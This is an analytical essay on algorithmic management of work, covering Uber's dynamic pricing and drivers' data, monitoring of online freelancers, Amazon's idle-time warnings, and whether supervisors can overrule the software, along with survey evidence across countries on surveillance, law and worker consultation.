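In Britain, Uber used to set fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that it does not disclose. It removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Since the winter of 2024–25, drivers have been able to see Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of each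 trip.

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers obtain their data, to find out what had changed. They used data protection law to get Uber's records for 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A driver's request typically produced 40 to 45 files. The records included passenger fares, which drivers' reports no longer showed.

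Uber's average share of a fare was still 25% under dynamic pricing, as the company had said, but it took a larger share of expensive trips, so its share of total fares was higher. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's revenue after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on trips. They adjusted some of their pay figures for inflation but mention no adjustment here, so rising prices may account for part of the increase.

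Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused this. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed, and drivers who volunteer their data to a campaigning group may be unhappier with Uber than most. It is easier to establish that drivers lost information, because they can no longer check Uber's share of a trip.

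Binns and colleagues also argue that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience less useful. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested how well the models predicted pay in a later year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The low score may be due more to something odd in the 2022 data than to dynamic pricing, because models trained on older trips still predicted pay well. One trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. A model trained on 2023 trips also did well for 2024, so drivers could probably have relearned whatever had changed.

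A more serious possibility is that Uber offers drivers different pay for the same work based on what it knows about them. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) uses the title phrase to mean firms' use of detailed data to produce "unpredictable, variable, and personalized hourly pay". Dubal told Marketplace (*How ride hail companies use data to pay drivers less*, 2023) that two people could do the same job in the same way at the same time and earn vastly different amounts.

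A company might want to do this because it could then pay some drivers less. Suppose one driver will take a trip for £8 and another will not take it for less than £11. A company that cannot tell them apart has to offer £11 to be sure that whichever driver it asks will accept. If it can tell them apart, it can offer the first driver £8 and keep the difference. Drivers therefore have a reason to hide the lowest pay they will accept, just as Taylor's machinists had a reason to hide how fast they could work, but they reveal something about it whenever they take or refuse an offer.

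It is unclear whether Uber personalizes pay for individual drivers. Boston University's *Behind the Myth of Gig Work Benefits*, a report on one of Dubal's talks, says that the research draws on nine years of ethnographic studies and thousands of hours of conversations with workers. Such work can show that drivers get pay they cannot explain, but not what goes into the calculation. In a 2023 story from the radio station WFDD, two siblings could only guess why Uber had offered them different pay. The company told reporters that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers". The different offers do not disprove this, since Uber might be testing prices at random, and Dubal says that these companies experiment with pay constantly.

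Kala (2025) proposes a statistical test that compares drivers' earnings as algorithmic pay-setting reaches different groups at different times. If Uber infers from refusals that a driver is holding out for higher pay, the change should affect drivers who refuse many offers differently from those who refuse few. But such a difference could have another cause. Drivers who refuse many offers may be better at spotting bad trips, so a new pay system could help or hurt them even if it ignores their history. Only Uber's records of how it made each offer could show which explanation is correct. For now, personalized pay at Uber is plausible but unconfirmed, and drivers cannot check whether it happens.

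### Monitoring of online freelancers in 2026

Platform work done entirely online leaves even fuller records than driving. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports a survey, conducted with the European Labour Authority, of almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 EU countries. They included software developers, teachers and people who do very small tasks. About 78% said a platform tracked their working time, 67% said it monitored their communications, and 53% said it recorded their screens or keystrokes. More than 40% worked under a system of warnings for poor performance. Another 20% to 27% said their account could be suspended or closed immediately if they fell below a threshold, and about a third reported no such penalties.

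These figures cover only remote work, so they cannot be combined with the studies of drivers to describe platforms in general. The article does not explain how the survey recruited people, which matters because there is no complete list of online platform workers to sample from at random. Workers may also be unaware of some monitoring. A single survey cannot show that control has increased, because it has no earlier year for comparison.

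Eurofound sorted survey respondents into four groups. The largest, at 43%, faced heavy monitoring, rankings, penalties and little choice of task. Almost a third had moderate monitoring but strong competition for rankings and little choice of task. Another 14% worked under intensive surveillance but could choose their tasks, so a platform can evidently learn a great deal about how people work without deciding which jobs they take. Platforms had little control of any kind over the last 14%.

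More than half of the software developers were in the most tightly controlled group, although the history of scientific management would lead one to expect the opposite. Eurofound suggests that platforms split professional work into smaller tasks that software can manage. That may be right, but the survey measured how platforms monitor, rank, penalize and assign work to people, which doesn't establish who decides how to write the code. Screenshots taken every few minutes can show that a developer is working, but not whether the design is good. Developers may have lost privacy and the choice of which tasks to do, while still making most of the decisions about how to do them.

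### How much choice drivers have

In a seven-year study of ride-hailing, Cameron (2024) found that many drivers enjoyed the job and felt that it gave them choices. Cameron also drove part time for three years and, according to an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, never spoke to an Uber employee. A driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a small decision, such as whether to accept a ride, move to a busier area or switch off the app.

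When making these decisions, some drivers generally followed the app's suggestions in the hope of earning more. Others tried to trick it, for instance by declining several rides in a row to push up the surge price. Cameron argues that both approaches made drivers feel skilful and produced consent, meaning active and enthusiastic cooperation with what the company wants. Drivers who try to trick the app still stay online, which is the company's main aim.

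This is close to the game that Burawoy described in the Chicago engine plant. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) argues that his account doesn't fit the new workplace, because algorithmic management relies more on surveillance and opaque decisions than on consent. The two positions can be reconciled, since workers can enjoy a game while the platform watches every move and changes the rules. Uber also records every trip, which gives it far more information than the managers in Chicago had.

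In the 2024 study, Cameron calls this work a "good bad" job, one that people find attractive partly because their choices hide its deeper problems. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much those choices are worth, which depends on the decision.

Drivers have more discretion over their hours than over any other part of their work, but they have less of it when they need more money than ordinary fares provide. Rosenblat and Stark describe hourly pay guarantees that typically required drivers to accept 90% of requests, finish at least one trip an hour and stay online for 50 minutes of every hour. Meeting those conditions was much like working a shift. Drivers with another job could do without the guarantee, but those who needed the money for rent may not have been able to.

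They have less discretion over which trips to take. They can refuse a trip, but they often cannot tell what the consequences will be. In a workshop that Binns and colleagues held with 15 British drivers, one described wondering during a quiet spell whether the system was ignoring him because he had just rejected two jobs. He decided that he had better accept the next one. Even if he was wrong about the system, the uncertainty affected what he did, so a company may be able to discourage refusals without penalizing them. In the American study, Uber openly warned at least one driver that he risked deactivation if passengers kept complaining that he cancelled trips to wait for a surge.

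Drivers have no say over prices or scoring rules. Uber could change its rates at any time, and one American driver told Rosenblat and Stark that he sometimes had to accept new terms on his phone before he could start work. The many small choices drivers make each day do not make up for this, because none of them affects what the company charges, what it keeps or what it counts as good work.

Drivers' satisfaction is also a poor measure of their control, since the least satisfied tend to leave. By Uber's figures, slightly more than half of the drivers who started in 2013 were still active a little over a year later. Interviews with current drivers miss most of the people who left because they did not value the choices the work offered.

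The evidence that platforms have gained information at workers' expense is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have taken away discretion. Rahman's freelancers and Uber's British drivers both lost access to information they could previously check. Whether workers have lost discretion depends on the earlier job used for comparison. A driver who used to work fixed shifts has gained control over hours, while a taxi driver who used to pick trips from a list has lost control over which jobs to take, although the evidence for that loss is largely one man's account.

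## What supervisors still decide, and whether they can overrule the system

An Uber driver may work for years without meeting a manager. Amazon's warehouses have both floor managers and software that tracks how fast each person works, so they are a better place to learn what supervisors still decide once a company has automated part of their job.

An outside lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organize, that the company's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The lawyer made the statement in a letter to the board after a worker complained to it about his dismissal. The Verge published extracts in April 2019, and CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* dates the letter to 4 September 2018. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore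 warehouse for low productivity since August 2017. Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, which reprints part of The Verge's story, adds that the warehouse had about 2,500 full-time workers when the story came out. At that size, Amazon was dismissing about 11% of them a year for low productivity.

Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people, and that managers could intervene. In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company blames its lawyer for the error and says it is correcting the record with the board. The NLRB case page *Amazon, Inc* (2018) lists a Baltimore complaint that was withdrawn nine days after the date on the letter. The place and dates suggest that this was the complaint the lawyer was answering. If so, the board never had to decide which account was right.

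The two accounts may both be true, since software could issue every notice without asking anyone and a supervisor could still cancel one afterwards. KUOW reports that, according to the letter, managers asked about absences every day and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. After several warnings, though, the system ended the worker's employment automatically. To judge how much authority supervisors had, we would need to know how many notices they cancelled and what happened to supervisors who cancelled many.

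### How an idle scanner leads to a warning

Amazon's scanners record each item a worker handles, and the company counts long gaps between scans as "time off task". Vice's *Internal Documents Show Amazon’s Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* (2022) describes the rules that managers at the company's Staten Island warehouse in New York had to follow in 2019. A worker got a first written warning for 30 to 59 unexplained minutes in a day, and a final warning for a second such day within a year or for an hour or more in one day. Amazon dismissed people for two unexplained hours in one day, or for another 30 minutes after a final warning.

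Each shift, a program at Amazon ranked workers by idle time. The manager had to question the worker with the most idle time, whom Amazon called the "top offender", about every gap. The manager subtracted the minutes with a good reason and issued a warning if the remainder was over a limit. If the top offender had good reasons for the idle time, the manager moved on to the next person.

A sample case in the documents lists five gaps that add up to 51 minutes, although Vice gives the total as 47. Amazon forgave 10 minutes in the toilet and 5 minutes of equipment trouble, which a colleague had confirmed. It did not forgive 15 minutes spent going to the wrong floor, 10 minutes talking to another worker, or 11 minutes that the worker could not remember. That left more than 30 minutes on either total, enough for a written warning. If the manager had accepted that going to the wrong floor was an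 honest mistake, there would have been no warning.

The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by staff working for Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a real case from December 2023 that was just as close. An Amazon worker with 48 idle minutes explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. His manager exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave him a written warning for the remaining 34. Exempting five more minutes would have spared him the warning. Amazon has called the report's main premise, that its pursuit of speed causes injuries, fundamentally flawed. The committee relied heavily on workers' accounts because Amazon gave it only 285 documents in eighteen months, but this case comes from one of those documents.

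Supervisors therefore had real authority over some warnings. They may have used it unevenly, since a whole toilet break is excused in the New York sample, while the manager in 2023 excused only the walk. But only people above them could change the 30-minute limit or decide that the company should stop counting toilet breaks as idle time.

It is hard to tell how many workers lost their jobs this way. Amazon has said that less than 1% of its terminations in 2019 were for time off task or low productivity. If the 300 dismissals in Baltimore were under 1% of that warehouse's terminations, it would have had to terminate more than 30,000 people in 13 months. Either Baltimore was very unusual, or Amazon changed its practice or how it counted.

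### Who sets the pace

Supervisors have even less say over how fast people must work. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes internal instructions for Amazon's Canadian warehouses, which set targets at the pace that 75% of workers already meet or beat. If everyone speeds up by 10%, the next target can rise by 10%, and the slower workers are no safer than before. Burawoy's machine operators held back output to keep their targets from rising, but this is harder to hide when a scanner records each item.

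The slowest 5% then become eligible for discipline. In a team of 200, that is always ten people, however fast the team works. According to the Senate HELP Committee, in 2020 Amazon considered disciplining them only if they were also working at half the expected rate or less, a condition that could have spared all ten. The committee could not determine whether the company still applied this condition.

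In at least several US warehouses, low-level managers have to audit the slowest workers every shift. A program lists the day's audits and the questions to ask. In one audit, the manager checks whether a worker takes less than one second to read the screen and identify the number of items. Taylor's shop-floor bosses had a similar job. An Amazon manager told the committee that when results were poor, her own managers would say that doing her audits would have improved them. She disliked pushing people to work harder and asked, "What if that person's having a bad day?" A supervisor might well know about a bad day that a scanner would not record.

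### Supervisors as workers see them, and as they see themselves

Workers who depend on a supervisor to correct their records tend to see that person as powerful. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers in the United States. It draws mainly on three online communities, along with interviews with 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states. The tracking system recorded picking and packing but missed jobs such as restocking a station or training a colleague. If nobody entered those by hand, the worker appeared idle. Managers decided whether to believe a worker's explanation, and they could edit the record.

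One worker's record wrongly showed an hour-long break. The managers believed the worker, who attributed this to a decent relationship with them and thought others might have had trouble. Evidently a manager who decides the exceptions can play favourites, as the old foremen could. Another worker said that managers hid hours in the system to improve their own productivity figures.

The study is good evidence that supervisors have discretion over workers, but because it interviewed no managers, it cannot show how much discretion they have when their own bosses disagree with them. Managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses describe much tighter limits in *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, which draws on interviews with 26 of them in 2018–19 and 2023–25. They ranged from new area managers to department heads. The researchers found them through personal contacts and warn that frustrated managers may have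 been more eager to talk.

Almost all of these managers doubted the company's forecasts. One said the error rate could be 40% or 50%, so his team made its own plan without telling higher managers and used leave or overtime to cover the difference. Another had noticed that Germans ordered more when it rained for weeks in summer. Everyone at the warehouse knew to prepare overtime, but the data team in Seattle did not seem to have made the connection. Some managers kept private spreadsheets. To protect a worker with poor figures, they might blame a broken computer or quote the company's own "Leadership Principles" in the worker's favour.

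In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these managers had some real authority over staffing without the formal authority to depart from the plan, the reverse of the store manager who signs a roster without reading it. Their position was precarious because they kept this real authority only as long as their superiors did not look closely. One manager who often took the employees' side lost the support of the human resources department. Another got a reprimand for asking questions in an international meeting. A third said that protecting workers this way took too much extra work and explaining to keep up for long.

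*The Algorithm's Middlemen* concludes that algorithmic management changes supervisors' discretion rather than erasing it, and that their hidden corrections help keep the system going. When managers secretly fix a bad forecast, headquarters sees a plan and a warehouse that delivered on time, so it has no reason to improve the forecast and may decide it can do without the people correcting it. The researchers treat Poland as an extreme case, with weak unions and few formal ways to object. Even within Amazon, one manager said, French and British colleagues in the same international meetings openly said when something could not be done.

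Most platforms have no supervisor who could object. In their 2025 essay *The Ghost of Middle Management*, Vertesi and Enriquez argue that platform companies leave middle managers out altogether, which they call "automation by omission". Software replaces only part of what those managers did, and workers do much of the rest without pay. If a courier arrives at a restaurant that has closed early, for example, the courier has to work out what to do, calm the customer and persuade a support line that the failed delivery was not the courier's fault. A supervisor used to deal with problems like these and could also cancel the order or pay someone for the wasted trip, but the courier has no authority to do either. The essay is mainly about what kind of organization a platform is, so it explains how this could happen better than it measures how often it does.

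Workers at an ordinary employer can have the same trouble finding someone in charge. In an account published by SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, the wife of a worker at Amazon's New York warehouse tried to find out why his disability payments had stopped. One of the staff she managed to reach restored them. After that she mostly got phone menus, automatic replies, and voicemails asking whether her husband was coming back to work. A staff member could correct a mistake, but nobody seems to have been responsible for the whole case.

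The findings differ mainly because the studies count different decisions. Amazon's supervisors can excuse a worker from the standard, which matters a great deal to that worker, but they cannot set the standard or, in Poland, openly dispute it. Yet managers in surveys often report that such tools give them more autonomy. Someone who thinks a supervisor's job is to handle exceptions would see little change, but a foreman of the kind Taylor wanted to abolish would think he had lost most of his job. He would have lost it to other people, though, because even if no supervisor in Baltimore ever saw a dismissal before it took effect, Amazon executives had chosen the rule and could change it.

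### Why supervisors may let a bad decision stand

A supervisor who wants to overrule a warning needs information that the software lacks. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) reports that Gerald Bryson counted thousands of items by hand over three days in 2018 and received a write-up for 22 errors, one of which was counting 19 products in a bin that held 20. Six such write-ups in a year would have led to his firing. A reviewer who opened that bin would have confirmed the error, but could not have judged from a list of mistakes alone whether 22 in several thousand was a poor result.

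Reviewers also need time. Suppose a supervisor has 60 minutes a shift to review flagged cases. Checking one properly takes 15 minutes, enough to talk to the worker, look at the equipment log and ask a colleague. One flag in five is a mistake, and a proper check always finds it. The supervisor checks four cases, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread.

| Flagged cases per shift | Minutes per case, if shared equally | Cases checked properly | Mistaken warnings that stand, on average | Share of flags overruled |
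|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| 12 | 5 | 4 | 1.6 | 7% |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 5.2 | 3% |
| 60 | 1 | 4 | 11.2 | 1% |

The software is equally bad in every row. But someone at headquarters who saw the share of overruled flags fall from 20% to 1% could easily conclude that the software had improved and allow even less time for review.

The Staten Island rules partly avoided this problem because a manager had to question only one person per shift, or a few if the first had a good excuse. But the program selected the people with the most idle minutes, whose cases were not necessarily the most doubtful.

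A large company can usually afford proper checks. Claims Journal's version of the Reuters story reports more than 13,000 notices at the Staten Island warehouse in the year to April 2020, or about 36 a day. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 3,250 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. The true figure would be higher, because managers also have to look into flags that do not lead to a notice, but it would still be small for one of Amazon's largest US warehouses. If supervisors there lacked time to investigate, it was mostly because the company had given them other work.

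Time does not help a supervisor who is afraid to use it. Let p be the probability, in the supervisor's judgement, that a warning is undeserved. Cancelling a warning that the worker did deserve costs the supervisor b in blame from above, while letting an undeserved one stand costs the supervisor c. The supervisor does better to cancel only if

p × c > (1 − p) × b, or in other words p > b / (b + c).

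If a supervisor would lose as much by cancelling a deserved warning (b) as by letting an undeserved one stand (c), the supervisor should cancel any warning that is more likely wrong than right. If b is nine times c, the supervisor should cancel only when more than 90% sure that the warning is wrong. The worker bears most of the harm from an undeserved warning, so c may be little more than a guilty conscience. Because b depends on how the company treats supervisors who overrule the system, the company can discourage overrides without forbidding any.

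Psychologists have a different explanation for why people approve bad recommendations. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on people working with automated monitors and decision aids. Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the software did not flag them, or to follow wrong recommendations even when other information contradicts them. Both experts and beginners make these errors, and training and instructions do not reliably prevent them. A related problem, complacency, appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, as they usually do for a supervisor on a busy warehouse floor.

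Much of this research used simulated cockpits and control rooms, where the automation was usually right and participants had good reason to trust it. The Polish managers laughed at their forecasts, and the salespeople in Pachidi and colleagues' study did not trust their system either. Excessive trust is therefore probably not the main reason warehouse supervisors comply. It may be more of a problem when it leads them to overlook what the ranking leaves out. A supervisor who looks only at the slowest workers could miss someone who is keeping up despite an injured back.

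A company should show the software's mistakes to supervisors who trust it too much. But more training on automation bias wouldn't help supervisors who already know the software is wrong. They need protection from their own managers if they overrule it.

### A reviewer in name only

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Ben Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are automatic in practice but include a person to approve the results. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger data, and content moderation at Facebook. A company may want such a person because the law requires one, or because customers and workers may find a decision easier to accept if a person has signed it.

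The person who signs can also end up taking the blame. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice in. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming the pilots alone hides how the design of the automation had left them unprepared.

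An Amazon supervisor could be in a similar position. If managers can always intervene, as the company says, then whenever a worker gets an unfair warning, some manager failed to stop it. But that manager may also have to answer to a boss for intervening too often.

Courts have begun to examine whether human reviewers play a real part in automated decisions. EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this rule to Uber, which had deactivated drivers in Britain and Portugal for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that the reviewers' role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what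 qualifications they had, or that they had talked to the drivers before deciding. On the same day the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain to drivers how its software used fraud scores and profiles of their earnings to allocate work.

These rulings make it harder for a company to rely on a nominal reviewer, because it has to show what that person did. The drivers mainly won information and a better chance to contest the decisions. A company could respond by giving its reviewers more time and authority, or by keeping better records of the same brief checks.

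Ben Green doubts that adding a reviewer is the right remedy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them, and argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. Green was writing about governments, which owe the public an explanation that private employers usually do not, but his objection applies to employers too. If nobody has checked whether supervisors catch the system's mistakes, their right to overrule it is a poor reason to let it dismiss people.

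### When a review changes the outcome

Reviews are most likely to change an outcome when they happen soon after the event. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon sometimes disciplined workers days or weeks after the idle time in question, when few people could remember what they had been doing. One worker tracked her time in a notebook, and another used a timer on a watch. The Staten Island rules were better on timing because they had managers pick someone to question every shift.

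Even a prompt and fairly careful review may not change the outcome when a worker's idle time is far over the limit. Vice describes a Staten Island worker whose scanner was idle for 3 hours and 57 minutes in one day in 2019. The manager went through the gaps one by one, and the worker accounted for 1 hour and 12 minutes, including a problem with the workstation. That left 2 hours and 45 minutes unexplained, and Amazon dismissed the worker. A reviewer with limited time could help more by focusing on cases near a threshold, like the one with 34 minutes, where a single accepted explanation changes the result.

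The reviewer must also be free to disagree. Wagner's criteria for meaningful human involvement include enough time, suitable qualifications, access to the relevant information and the authority to change the decision. The Polish interviews suggest another criterion, that the reviewer's pay and prospects should not depend on the numbers under review. Amazon has said that workers can appeal against a termination. Such an appeal protects workers better if it goes to someone outside the warehouse's chain of command, who gains nothing from a higher scanning rate.

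Cancelling a warning helps one worker but leaves the rule that produced it in place. If fifty managers exempt the walk to the toilet, the company could stop counting it, but only if the managers record their reasons and somebody with authority over the rule reads them. Managers who correct the system in secret cannot change the rule this way, although *The Algorithm's Middlemen* notes that a company may eventually adopt a common workaround as official procedure.

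An employer can also test whether supervisors catch the system's errors. Each month it could add to the review queue a few records it knows are wrong, such as an hour logged as a break when the worker was unloading a lorry. It could then count how many the supervisors cancel before a warning goes out.

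## How effects vary with law, bargaining and consultation

Managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses said that their French and British colleagues could object to a plan more openly than they could. A system's effect on people's discretion may therefore depend on the country as well as the software. Several recent surveys are large enough to compare countries. They all find algorithmic management in ordinary workplaces, but their figures differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

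### What the surveys count

The highest figures come from the OECD's survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that the polling company Ipsos questioned them between June and August 2024, and that they answered for workplaces with 20 or more people. The table gives the share of firms with each kind of software. The last row comes from Stan and the others from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

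| Software that | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| does any of the 15 things on the OECD's list | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instructs workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitors workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| sanctions poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

A firm counts in the first row if it uses any one of the 15 tools, so the total can be high even when each tool is rare. If each tool were present in 10% of firms, independently of the others, about 21% of firms (0.9^15) would have none, and the other 79% would count as users of algorithmic management. Real firms do not pick tools at random, and European users typically have three to five, so the list inflates the real figures by less than this.

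Surveys of workers give much lower numbers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, in which 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said that one allocated their tasks, and 10% said that one determined their working hours. Some employees are in more than one group, so the share in at least one is between 19% and 47%.

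Both surveys can be right. If a factory with 500 employees uses software to schedule its 20 drivers, its manager will report a tool, but the software schedules only 4% of the employees. Workers may also not know which tools their employer uses. *Algorithmic Management*, a study on the website of the union federation UNI Europa (not Wood's paper of the same title), surveyed 1,395 people about such tools. A third knew of some at their workplace, a third believed there were none, and the rest did not know.

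In the October 2026 Flash Eurobarometer, an EU survey of small and medium-sized companies, 42% of companies used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*). Nearly half distrusted AI for staffing decisions. Use and distrust can coexist because a company might use AI to forecast sales but not trust it to choose whom to promote.

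### What workers and managers report

In 2024 and 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers in all 27 EU countries. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the survey to compare kinds of algorithmic management. Overall, workers under these systems had less autonomy, found it harder to take breaks and reported more stress. The link with lost discretion was strongest when software directed how people did their tasks and how fast they worked. Workers who faced several practices at once tended to be worse off than those who faced one.

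Eurofound found that job strain, which it defines as demands that exceed a worker's resources, was most closely linked to performance monitoring and automated scheduling, and least closely to automated task allocation. This seems to conflict with the Joint Research Centre's result because the two studies measured different things. A program that chooses a technician's next repair may leave the technician free to decide how to do it, while one that prescribes and times each step does not. Strain also differs from a lack of discretion, because a worker can have plenty of say over a job and still have too much to do.

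Among people already under strain from their jobs, those whose performance a program monitored were more exhausted than one would expect from strain and monitoring separately. They also reported more conflict between work and family. Automated scheduling had, if anything, a slight opposite effect in these jobs. Eurofound does not explain why, but a program that follows fixed rules may sometimes be better than a supervisor who changes the roster at short notice.

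Managers are more positive. In the OECD's survey, 60% of those who used the tools thought their own decisions had improved, and they credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the full paper on the survey, reports that managers also thought the tools often made their jobs more satisfying. Still, nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, most often unclear accountability for wrong decisions.

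The survey supports the view that middle managers do not feel pushed aside by software, but it doesn't show from whom they gained autonomy. They may feel freer because they can see everyone's output on a screen and have less reason to consult workers about how the work is going. They may instead have gained freedom from headquarters, which would mean that control had become less concentrated. Or they may make more decisions a day within limits that someone else has set, like the Amazon supervisors who can excuse idle minutes but cannot change the threshold.

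### What correlations cannot show

Most of these results come from comparing workers who have algorithmic management with workers who do not, at one point in time. The two groups can differ even if the software has changed nothing, because employers can more easily automate the management of jobs that were already tightly controlled.

Suppose that 60% of warehouse pickers and 20% of office workers have little say over their pace, whether or not software monitors them. If software monitors 50 of 100 pickers and 10 of 100 office workers, 32 of the 60 monitored people (30 pickers and 2 office workers) have little say, or 53%. Among the 140 unmonitored people, 48 have little say, or 34%. This gap arises only because pickers make up a larger share of the monitored group, but it makes monitoring appear to reduce people's say over their pace.

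Comparing pickers only with other pickers would fix the problem in this example, but it would not help if warehouses with poor management were also the first to buy monitoring software, or if unhappy workers were more likely to notice it. Even a study that followed the same workers before and after a system arrived would not show whether a supervisor, headquarters or a vendor now made the decisions those workers used to make.

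*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another Joint Research Centre paper, found that some forms of algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western Europe, job quality was generally about the same for workers with and without them. The paper argues that labour market institutions, such as unions, collective agreements and employment law, prevent this harm in Western Europe.

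That explanation is plausible, because collective agreements cover far fewer workers in Poland and Hungary than in France or Spain. But the paper also found that people in routine manual jobs were more likely to work under close monitoring. If such jobs are more common in the East, or if multinational companies put their most standardized operations there, East and West could differ as much in their industries as in their institutions. The neutral average in the West could also be the result of some workers losing discretion while others gained it. Comparing one company's sites in several countries, all running the same software, would separate these explanations better.

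### Software that punishes workers

The gap between the United States and Europe is widest for software that sanctions poor performance. Stan's figures are 67% for the United States, 4% for each of the four European countries and 1% for Japan. Their unweighted average is 14%, which matches the average for all six countries in the OECD's own brief.

The gap may still be somewhat exaggerated. American managers reported the same rate, 90%, for software that instructs workers, software that monitors them and software that evaluates them, and the OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% said their firm had ten or more of the 15 tools. American firms may buy large packages that include most of these tools, but some managers may also have said yes to most of the list without checking what their firm had. That could explain part of the difference, though probably not a rate almost seventeen times as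 high.

Stan attributes the gap to the law and reports that the OECD does too. But the OECD's brief lists regulation as only one possible reason why firms avoid the more intrusive tools, along with the attitudes of firms and workers, and talks between employers and workers' representatives. Firms' reasons for having no algorithmic management at all suggest that workers' influence may matter. Cost was the main reason in every country. The second was staff resistance in all four European countries and Japan, but a lack of skills in the United States. American employers either met less resistance or were less worried about it.

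### What happens when firms consult their workers

Managers at almost two-thirds of the firms in the OECD's survey said their firm had consulted workers or their representatives about these tools. But Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the company installs it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, consultation gives management some of the workers' information, while management keeps all the formal authority.

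*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports on an OECD project that tested consultation through a laboratory experiment run in three German manufacturing firms. Workers used a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers could alter to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council (a body elected by employees to represent them) then discussed how the system should operate. They agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and make the job better.

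Aloisi and De Stefano write that consultation in this experiment preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. This slightly overstates the result, which rests on participants' judgments of a simulation rather than a year of running the agreed design in a factory. The firms were also in a country where managers are used to negotiating with works councils, and those that agreed to take part may have had better relations with their staff than most. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people, in other industries and countries. The experiment does establish that the most productive design and the most pleasant one can be similar, though a firm that never asks its workers might not find this out.

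In Germany, an employer needs the works council's approval to introduce any technical system that could monitor performance, and the council can also examine the system's effects on stress and data protection. These powers go beyond consultation and give the council a share of the formal authority over the system. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) studies what happened under these rules at a logistics company that recorded workers' movements to improve its processes.

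People at the company set the system's goals, produced the data and then analysed them. Managers did not set out to watch individuals. A company can use movement data to find unused minutes in people's shifts and make them work harder, or to find bottlenecks and breakdowns that slow everyone down, and German law makes it easier for workers to push for the second use. The company also needed workers' help to interpret the data, because an analyst who does not know the job can learn little from them. Even so, knowledge became concentrated at the centre of the company, and workers had less power than before.

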